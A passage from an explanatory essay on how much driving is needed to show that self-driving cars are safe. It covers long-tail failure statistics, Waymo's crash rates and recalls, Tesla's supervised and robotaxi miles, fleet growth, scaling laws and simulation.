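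Real software can behave much like the second car. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures rose only by a factor of 3.65. A square-root law like the long-tailed car's would predict a factor of about 3.4. They also cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

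The model may be too optimistic for a car that learns, because it assumes perfect repairs, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. It may instead be too pessimistic, because a system that learns from one strange situation may get better at similar ones, so that learning from one failure could prevent many kinds. This would shorten the tail of the sum, and the developer would need less exposure.

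Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study the testing of self-driving cars, describe a related obstacle as the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare that almost all driving data contains little information about them. If a dangerous event happens once in 100,000 miles, a million miles supplies only about ten examples, and these may differ in weather, road layout and what other drivers did. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because each new failure takes longer to find. Engineers can simulate rare events more often than they really occur and then correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling, but they first need to know which events to simulate.

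### Minor events as indicators

Minor failures are far more common than deaths, so a tester can measure their rate much sooner. The RAND report's figures for human drivers show about one death for every 174 reported crashes. If a fleet crashed about as often as human drivers, a tester could estimate its crash rate to within 20% after 51 million miles, then divide by 174 to predict its death rate, without waiting for the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure that rate directly.

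But that ratio comes from human drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes and distraction in 10%, according to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite. Neither affects a self-driving system, so its fatal crashes will have other causes and its ratio of deaths to crashes could be quite different. If a system had half as many crashes as human drivers but three times as many deaths per crash, it would cause 50% more deaths.

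There is little evidence on whether minor and severe events rise and fall together in self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock describe a 2016 comparison of Google's cars with human drivers, which found that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property but had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. Even for human drivers, the ratio of deaths to crashes is not fixed. Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall in the US death rate since 1994 to better vehicle design, and a car body that protects people better reduces deaths without reducing crashes. To find out whether minor crashes predict deaths for self-driving cars, researchers would need to observe enough deaths to compare the two, which would again require a great many miles of driving.

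A minor event is more useful when the severe one cannot happen without it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from an industry standard for automatic emergency brakes, in which the system must brake by mistake no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Most mistaken braking causes no collision, so the requirement is cautious, and no one has to assume a ratio of mistaken braking to collisions. However, it covers only one hazard. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

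### Why new drivers get a licence without this proof

Teenagers get a driving licence after a short examination, but no human driver has passed the failure-free test, which requires 275 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, so the test would take about 380 lifetimes.

One justification for relying on a driving test is that the examiner has very strong prior evidence. Other people with similar eyes, brains and upbringing have driven trillions of miles, so the authorities already know roughly how often licensed drivers kill someone. The test only has to check that the candidate is not unusually bad. In the Bayesian example, this is like starting with a high θ supported by a vast record. A new kind of driving system does not belong to a population with such a record, although a new version of an established system might.

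A bad human driver can also cause only limited harm. Someone ten times as dangerous as average would cause, on average, about 0.08 deaths in a lifetime of driving. If software with the same flaw drove 100,000 cars 12,000 miles each per year, it would cause about 130 deaths a year, compared with about 13 for average human drivers. Keeping the first fleet small limits this harm, which is one argument for the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommend before widespread use.

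## Releasing in stages: what self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving car companies release their cars in stages and gather evidence as they go, because no company could drive hundreds of millions of test miles before carrying its first passenger. At first, an employee sits at the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Then the car drives in a small area with nobody at the wheel. Later, the company adds paying passengers, new cities and freeways. Each step enlarges the car's operating domain, meaning the roads, places and weather in which it may drive. After each step, the company or its regulator decides whether to expand, hold while engineers make repairs, or withdraw. Keeping the fleet small in the early stages limits harm but also slows the collection of evidence.

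California requires a separate permit for each of these stages. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permission to test with a driver. Only six had ever received a permit to test without one, and only three a permit to offer a driverless service.

Waymo also reviews each software release itself. It prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash statistics later provide a check on that judgement.

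### Waymo's expansion

In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Public freeway rides began in November 2025.

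Driverless miles are those with no human in the vehicle responsible for driving. Waymo calls them rider-only miles, although the car often has no rider. The year-end totals below come from figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which took them from Waymo's publications. The 7.1 million miles are those covered by an early peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers.

| Date | Driverless miles so far |
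|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 0.07 million |
| End of 2022 | 0.9 million |
| During 2023 | 7.1 million |
| End of 2023 | 10 million |
| End of 2024 | 50 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Annual mileage rose by about 60% in 2022, seventeenfold in 2023 and more than fourfold in 2024. By June 2026 the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). It drove about as far in the second quarter of 2026 as in all the years through 2024.

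### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. These are the results up to June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
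| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is so few that the fleet's true average over this distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by 58 gives the interval in the table, which treats the human benchmark as exact. Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles.

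Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

A fair comparison also requires the same unit for Waymo and human drivers. When two human drivers collide, two human-driven vehicles have crashed, but when a Waymo car collides with a human-driven car, only one Waymo vehicle has. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both groups. A reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes for humans and vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to the human rate, as it is.

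The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that human drivers also leave 32% of injury crashes unreported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

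Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for statistically significant results. The fleet must have passed the 275 million miles required by RAND's failure-free test in July 2026, but the test does not strictly apply because Waymo keeps changing its software. Data in the IIHS study suggest that human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles of such streets. If Waymo were only as safe as human drivers, it would have about a 2% chance of at most one fatal crash over that distance, and a 15% chance of at most three. Some or all of its three serious crashes may have involved deaths, so the published rates do not establish whether Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

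### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues work independently of Waymo but rely on its mileage figures. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. So the researchers read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, counting "maybe" as "yes". This left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68% (interval 60–75%). For injury crashes, the reduction is 81% (interval 68–89%).

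The 81% is very close to Waymo's own 82%, although the underlying rates differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, because they made no allowance for unreported crashes and used whole urban areas. They also put Waymo's rate at 0.28 instead of 0.67, because they left out injuries too slight for anyone to report. These two differences nearly cancel out. The match is partly luck, since the periods and mix of cities also differ, but two methods with such different weaknesses provide stronger evidence together than either alone.

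Some of the study's results are less clear. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, but the human figures there include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above, so 50 million miles were too few to tell whose rate was lower. By June 2026, after more driving, Waymo had had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, which was enough to show that its rate was lower.

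### Objections to the comparison

Some critics consider human drivers too low a bar, as in the Streetsblog USA headline *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which it had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models. That comparison accounts for newer cars more than for sober drivers. Still, sober, attentive drivers would have a lower injury crash rate than Waymo only if their rate were less than about a fifth of the human average.

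Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret, because nobody inside them can get hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the car was empty, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

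Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker for information when they meet something confusing. The statistics therefore describe cars that can call for help, and are no evidence of how the same cars would do without it. This is true even though an outside audit, which the company cites, found the cars autonomous by industry standards.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, since dividing them would leave too few crashes per version to compare. A bad update could therefore make the cars running it more dangerous for some time before the overall crash rate rose noticeably.

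### Three failures and their repairs

Waymo's recalls show how long the feedback loop takes for particular faults. The company owns its cars and can recall them by changing their software or restricting where they drive. Its recall reports to NHTSA give no mileage, so the fleet mileage totals below are estimates that assume steady growth between Waymo's published figures.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
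|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Fleet's driverless miles by then | about 120 million | about 230 million | about 225 million |
| Cars recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First remedy | software, 5–17 November | driving restrictions, same day | driving restrictions in April, software 16–29 June |
| Did it last? | most violations came later | final remedy still in development in May | cars entered closed lanes again in October |

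According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update caused the school bus fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses. The update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case about a week after the release, by which time the fleet had driven perhaps two or three million miles with the new software. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had the repair by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event.

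A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If the violations did stop then, the repair took about six months instead of eight weeks.

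In the flood case, a single empty Waymo car on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it reported the recall in May. Shrinking the operating domain is much quicker than teaching a car to handle the situation, but the company has to give up some service.

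In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better closure warnings in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo stopped freeway trips again and updated all its cars by 29 June.

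Crash reports would have given little warning of this fault. When Waymo announced the recall, NHTSA's data listed four incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix, none in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Waymo's published crash rates exclude freeways.

Waymo resumed freeway service but has since stopped it again. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that passengers could ride on Phoenix freeways from 29 July, with other cities to follow. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise closed freeway lanes. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed area on 9 November, according to the company's filing as reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. None of these cars hit anything.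 California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway driving across the United States. It was still working on a remedy when it announced another recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo announced a second recall the same day, for a fault that did cause a collision. In May a car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on and hit one of the vehicles. Waymo finished the update for this fault on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

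The long-tail calculation assumed perfect repairs, but Waymo's first repairs for school buses and closed lanes did not solve the problems, and an update created one fault in a fleet that had already driven more than 100 million miles. Most of the delay came from finding the cause, writing the repair and learning whether it had worked, rather than from a shortage of miles, since the fleet was driving millions of miles a week.

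### When one crash stops a programme

Two other companies each withdrew after a single crash. In March 2018, one of Uber's development cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck and thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. Cruise had also failed to report its crash fully to NHTSA, and it lost its California permits for driverless testing and service.

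Statistics played little visible part in either decision. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

Stopping after one death can still be reasonable. A car as safe as the average US driver has about a 1% chance of causing a death in its first million miles, so an early death is evidence that the car is less safe than that. But one crash can also end a programme with a good overall record, which gives companies a reason to expand more slowly than the expected harm alone would justify.

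A crash does not always have this effect. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but Waymo kept operating. The injuries were much less severe than in the Uber case, and Waymo had a long published record. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

### How much of the delay came from slow feedback

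Waymo's history has three periods, and slow feedback explains some of them better than others. From 2009 to 2020, the project had no public driverless service. It could have gathered far more experience with employees at the wheel, but it had driven only about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, a distance the fleet now covers in less than three days. Immature methods and cost probably explain this period better than slow feedback does. The neural networks that modern self-driving cars use to interpret camera images became practical only from about 2012, and every test car needed expensive sensors and a paid driver. Extra miles are also of limited use to engineers who do not yet have good ways to learn from them.

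The years from 2020 to 2022 fit the slow-feedback account better. Waymo had cars that could drive without a human, but they covered less than a million miles in those three years. Safety plausibly limited the size of each round, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But this need not hold growth to a fixed pace, since mileage then grew seventeenfold in a single year.

Since 2023, regulation has not always been the tightest limit. In November 2025, California allowed Waymo to operate across the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but the company had announced no timetable for using the new area, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also has to pay for its cars. It recalled 3,067 in late 2025 and 4,488 a year later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the second figure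 as the entire driverless fleet. Remote support probably shortened the delay, because a car with this support can enter service before it can handle every situation alone. Waymo says the support is part of why it can grow safely.

Slow feedback therefore probably accounts for several years of the delay, and immature methods and cost for most of the first decade. This judgement rests on the timeline of one successful company, and mileage figures alone cannot separate the causes. Freeway driving is the best evidence that slow feedback remained a problem after the methods improved. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public with modern software and after more than 100 million miles of city driving, yet a year later its cars were still entering closed lanes.

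## Enlarging the fleet to learn faster

A larger fleet runs into rare situations sooner, so its engineers can start fixing them sooner. Developers call the resulting cycle a data flywheel, because better software attracts more riders, who pay for more cars, which bring in more data. It works in five steps:

1. Cars flag unusual events, such as hard braking, a human taking over, or a pedestrian whose movements the software did not predict.
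2. Engineers, or models built for the purpose, select the useful recordings and label what happened in them.
3. Engineers retrain the system with the new examples.
4. They test the new version, in simulation and on the road, to check that it handles the flagged situation and has not become worse at anything else.
5. The company updates the fleet, often starting with a few cars, and watches for new problems.

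Most driving is uneventful, so the choice of training data matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding random ones. Retraining on near misses can also make a car too cautious, and counting collisions would not reveal this, so tests need to measure progress too. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) requires a model retrained in simulation to make at least 90% as much progress in control episodes as the model it started from.

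### What a larger fleet speeds up

Suppose a situation comes up once in R miles, engineers need k examples of it, and the fleet drives M miles a week. If labelling, retraining, testing and updating take W weeks, the whole cycle takes

T = kR/M + W

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would need 50 weeks to gather 20 examples of a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles. A fleet twice as large would need 25 weeks. If W is eight weeks, doubling the fleet shortens the cycle from 58 weeks to 33, but the cycle can't be shorter than eight weeks however large the fleet is.

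For common faults, W is most of the delay. Doubling the fleet might have revealed Waymo's school bus fault a few days sooner, but it would also have led to about twice as many violations while engineers worked on the repair.

A larger fleet doesn't speed up learning that depends on the time of year. A company with ten times as many cars in one city still gets only one winter of driving a year, although it can gain some time by driving in several climates. Few school buses run in summer, so Waymo's reported lack of school bus citations since March 2026 is weaker evidence of a lasting fix than it seems.

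### The arithmetic of fleet growth

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*. The table estimates how long it would take Waymo to get from 271.3 million miles in June 2026 to the 8.8 billion that RAND calculated are needed to measure a human-like death rate to within 20%. It assumes that Waymo drives 200 million miles in the first year and that each car keeps driving about 52,000 miles a year, as Waymo's cars did in mid-2026.

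| Yearly growth in miles driven | Time to reach 8.8 billion miles | Miles driven in the year it happens | Cars needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 years | 200 million | 3,900 |
| 25% | 11 years | 1.9 billion | 36,000 |
| 50% | 7.7 years | 3.4 billion | 66,000 |
| 100% | 5.5 years | 6.4 billion | 124,000 |

With yearly doubling, about half of all the miles would come from the final year. This would help with proof, because most of the evidence would concern recent software. Doubling would help less with learning if failures follow the long-tailed model described earlier, because the failure rate in that model is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance driven. Driving 32 times as far would then cut the rate by less than a factor of six.

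Doubling every year for more than five years would require about 30 times as many cars, enough passengers to fill them and permission to operate in many more places. Waymo would also need to avoid any crash or fault serious enough to halt its growth. Raising the money may be the easiest part. El Español reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

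Entering a new city takes time, however large the fleet is elsewhere. Waymo announced in October 2026 that it would enter Madrid. It plans to map the area with human drivers, then test with specialists at the wheel, and carry its first passengers in 2027.

The law can also limit fleet growth. The European Union allows companies to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). In the United States, a manufacturer needs an exemption to put cars without a steering wheel or pedals on the road, and may then add no more than 2,500 a year, cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports. This limit does not affect Waymo's converted ordinary cars, but it could affect Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had not requested an exemption for the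 Cybercab.

Waymo's mileage has more than doubled in a single year in the past, but its recent growth looks slower. If its recalls in late 2025 and late 2026 each covered every car, its fleet grew by 46% in a year. At that rate, and with no change in the distance each car drives, Waymo would reach 8.8 billion miles in about eight years.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla is a test of whether driving more miles is enough, because its customers drive far more than Waymo's fleet. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and is ready to take over. Customers drove about 6 million miles with it in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). By late November 2026, the cumulative total had passed 18 billion miles, about 7.2 billion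 of them in cities, as the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reported. The most recent billion miles took just over three weeks.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said safe unsupervised driving at scale may need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because of the long tail of rare situations. At the pace Teslarati reported, Tesla's customers would have passed that mark around May 2026. In October, with the total above 16 billion, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that technology was still the main obstacle to expanding its robotaxi service, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He expected regulation to become the main obstacle in the first half of 2027. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026) reported that he also expected unsupervised driving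 to reach customers' cars in the second quarter of that year.

By late November, Tesla's customers had driven about 50 times as far with FSD as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver, assuming Waymo kept adding 50 million miles a quarter. Yet Tesla's robotaxis had covered only about a sixtieth of Waymo's driverless distance. This counts against the idea that driving enough miles will by itself make a system reliable, though it doesn't refute Musk, who said only that the miles may be necessary.

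Supervised miles are more useful for improving a car than for proving it would be safe without a driver. When an owner takes over, the car may have made a mistake that engineers can study. But the crash rate depends on both the car and its driver. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of them, while another makes one every million miles and drivers catch 90%. Both would crash once every 10 million miles. Without drivers, the first would crash ten times as often as the second. Predicting driverless safety therefore requires knowing how many crashes the drivers prevented, which Tesla's mileage counter does not show.

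Crash rates from supervised driving can be misleading, as a rough comparison of Tesla and Waymo shows. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), written by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026 in which Tesla's driver assistance was in use. Customers drove roughly 8 billion miles with FSD in that time, which gives about 0.12 such crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's 0.29. But Tesla's figure includes easier highway miles, may miss some crashes, and depends on drivers who intervene, so it is not evidence that Tesla's cars would be safer than Waymo's without a human driver.

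### Tesla's driverless miles and crashes

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Driverless service reached Dallas and Houston in April, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026).

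In July, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Its reported total for 3 September was 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By its third-quarter results, the company was claiming almost 2 million (MundoNow, 2026, *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae*). Tesla's counter passed 6 million on 24 November, Amar Ujala reports.

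On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, 4 million more than the total from eight days earlier. Tesla described the miles as driverless, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether they included supervised driving. To add 4 million miles in eight days, each of about 1,300 cars would have had to drive nearly 400 miles a day. Tesla's robotaxis had averaged perhaps 90 a day earlier in the autumn, so the two totals probably count different things.

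Tesla's crash reports are few and incomplete. The company reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, all with monitors on board (Jacobs, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). By February 2026 the count was 14, including two crashes with minor injuries (CBS News, 2026, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). By November it was 43, of which Motorhead attributes 19 to cars with monitors and 24 to driverless cars.

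Jacobs compares Tesla's early rate, one crash per 55,000 miles, with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. This is unfair to Tesla, because companies must report many minor events that no driver would report to the police. Waymo had one crash per 98,600 miles by the same kind of count, according to Jacobs's earlier article *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, yet its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two companies' raw counts are not comparable either, because NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in 2025, when Waymo had already filed many reports and Tesla's service was just starting.

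The driverless figures do not support Motorhead's argument that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage. Tesla reported nine driverless crashes from May to July and fifteen in August and September. By a rough estimate, the cars had driven half a million miles by the end of July and drove another 1.5 million in the next two months. If anything, the crash rate roughly halved, though that drop could easily be due to chance.

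Injuries are also too rare to show much about safety. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). But NHTSA has a September report from Dallas of a robotaxi that hit a pothole at about 29 mph, after which a passenger said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the report lists a minor injury with hospitalisation. Over 3.11 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate would produce about two injury crashes, and human drivers would have five to twelve, depending on the benchmark. A single injury crash is compatible with a rate as low as Waymo's, but also with a rate slightly above the lower human benchmark.

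Tesla long withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential. The descriptions became public in May 2026 and showed that at least two crashes had happened while a remote worker was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead now counts five such crashes, three of them since driverless service began, and found none in more than 2,700 reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. Tesla still withholds the descriptions of four crashes in which test drivers were supervising Cybercabs. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found descriptions withheld when they examined crashes in customers' cars.

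Even complete records would not isolate the effect of mileage, because the two companies use different sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, notes that glare can blind a camera and that a system without backup sensors has to infer depth. If Tesla takes longer to become reliable, the reason may be its sensors rather than a limit on how much a system can learn from data.

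The cars also drive in different conditions. Tesla's driverless cars have mostly driven on slow streets and in parking lots. In the 43 crash reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Waymo covers larger areas and has offered freeway rides, although its published crash rates exclude freeways. In October 2026, Tesla still planned to extend its service to all hours, faster roads and more kinds of weather.

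### Scaling laws for driving data

Researchers can study the effect of volume more cleanly by training similar models on different amounts of data. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance improves with data, model size and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo to predict how cars, pedestrians and cyclists would move over the next 11 seconds. They used 447,000 hours of recordings of safety drivers driving by hand, covering 5.6 million miles. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers that distance in about ten days.

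If C is the computing power used for training, the best model size N and number of training examples D grew as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. A company whose data doubled every year would need to increase its computing power nearly fivefold each year to make the best use of it. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most recordings show ordinary driving, such as going straight, so a model needs many recordings to learn less common situations.

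Better prediction does not guarantee better driving. In an open-loop test, researchers compare a model's planned path with a human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulation, where its mistakes change what happens next. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second closed-loop scenes and counted a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased, roughly following a power law.

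*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 30,000 hours of driving and found that open-loop error closely followed a power law, but closed-loop driving stopped improving with more data beyond some point. The Waymo study had about 15 times as much data and enlarged its models as the data grew, which may explain its more encouraging result.

Even the Waymo results levelled off somewhat, and a power law with a fixed minimum fitted them better than one that falls towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified sensor information account for much of this minimum. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving. The failures they measured were common enough to count in short scenes, and many involved only driving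 too far or not far enough. The study is good evidence that more data and computing power together improve ordinary driving, but it does not show how quickly they reduce rare, serious crashes.

A fleet may also learn from the other road users it sees. When the researchers left the Waymo car's own path out of the training data, the models still learned to predict it. Ten miles of watching other road users were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so miles recorded by other vehicles might be worth less.

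### How long a latecomer needs

Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla claims to have done so within 18 months of opening its robotaxi service. Most of Waymo's early miles had an employee at the wheel, so driverless miles make a fairer comparison. Waymo passed 7.1 million driverless miles about three years after opening its driverless service to the public in 2020. Tesla reached 6 million ten months after it began removing safety monitors from its cars.

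However, Tesla's development time should be counted from an earlier date, because its customers had been driving with FSD since at least 2021. The company could also build on modern neural networks that did not exist when Google began in 2009. It expanded mainly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. California lets Waymo and Zoox carry paying passengers without a driver, but not Tesla. A latecomer can therefore develop a driverless service in considerably less time, but Tesla's example does not show that it can match Waymo's reliability as quickly.

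A latecomer that can build cars cheaply could gather proof quickly. If Tesla had 10,000 cars, each driving as far as one of Waymo's, it would cover the 275 million miles that the failure-free test requires in about six months. But a fleet that large would also do more harm if its cars turned out to be dangerous.

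## Replacing road miles with simulation and learned world models

Simulation lets developers run a car's software in artificial traffic, where a crash hurts nobody. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles without a driver, and the company reported that its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds (Waymo (2026), *The Waymo World Model*). If a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one, Waymo might already have the 8.8 billion miles that RAND calculated it would take to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers.

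Developers use simulation to train a system and to estimate its failure rate, and estimating demands more of the simulator. For training, situations only have to be realistic enough that the right response in simulation is also right on the road. How often each situation appears matters less for training but is essential for an estimate. Suppose a car crashes in one in five simulated encounters with a wrong-way driver. Engineers can start fixing the fault at once, but they can't calculate crashes per million miles until they know how often cars meet wrong-way drivers on real roads.

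Developers also need to test a car on scenes it didn't train on. A car that has practised one scene thousands of times will probably pass a test on that scene, but passing is weak evidence that it can handle new ones.

### Replaying recorded drives

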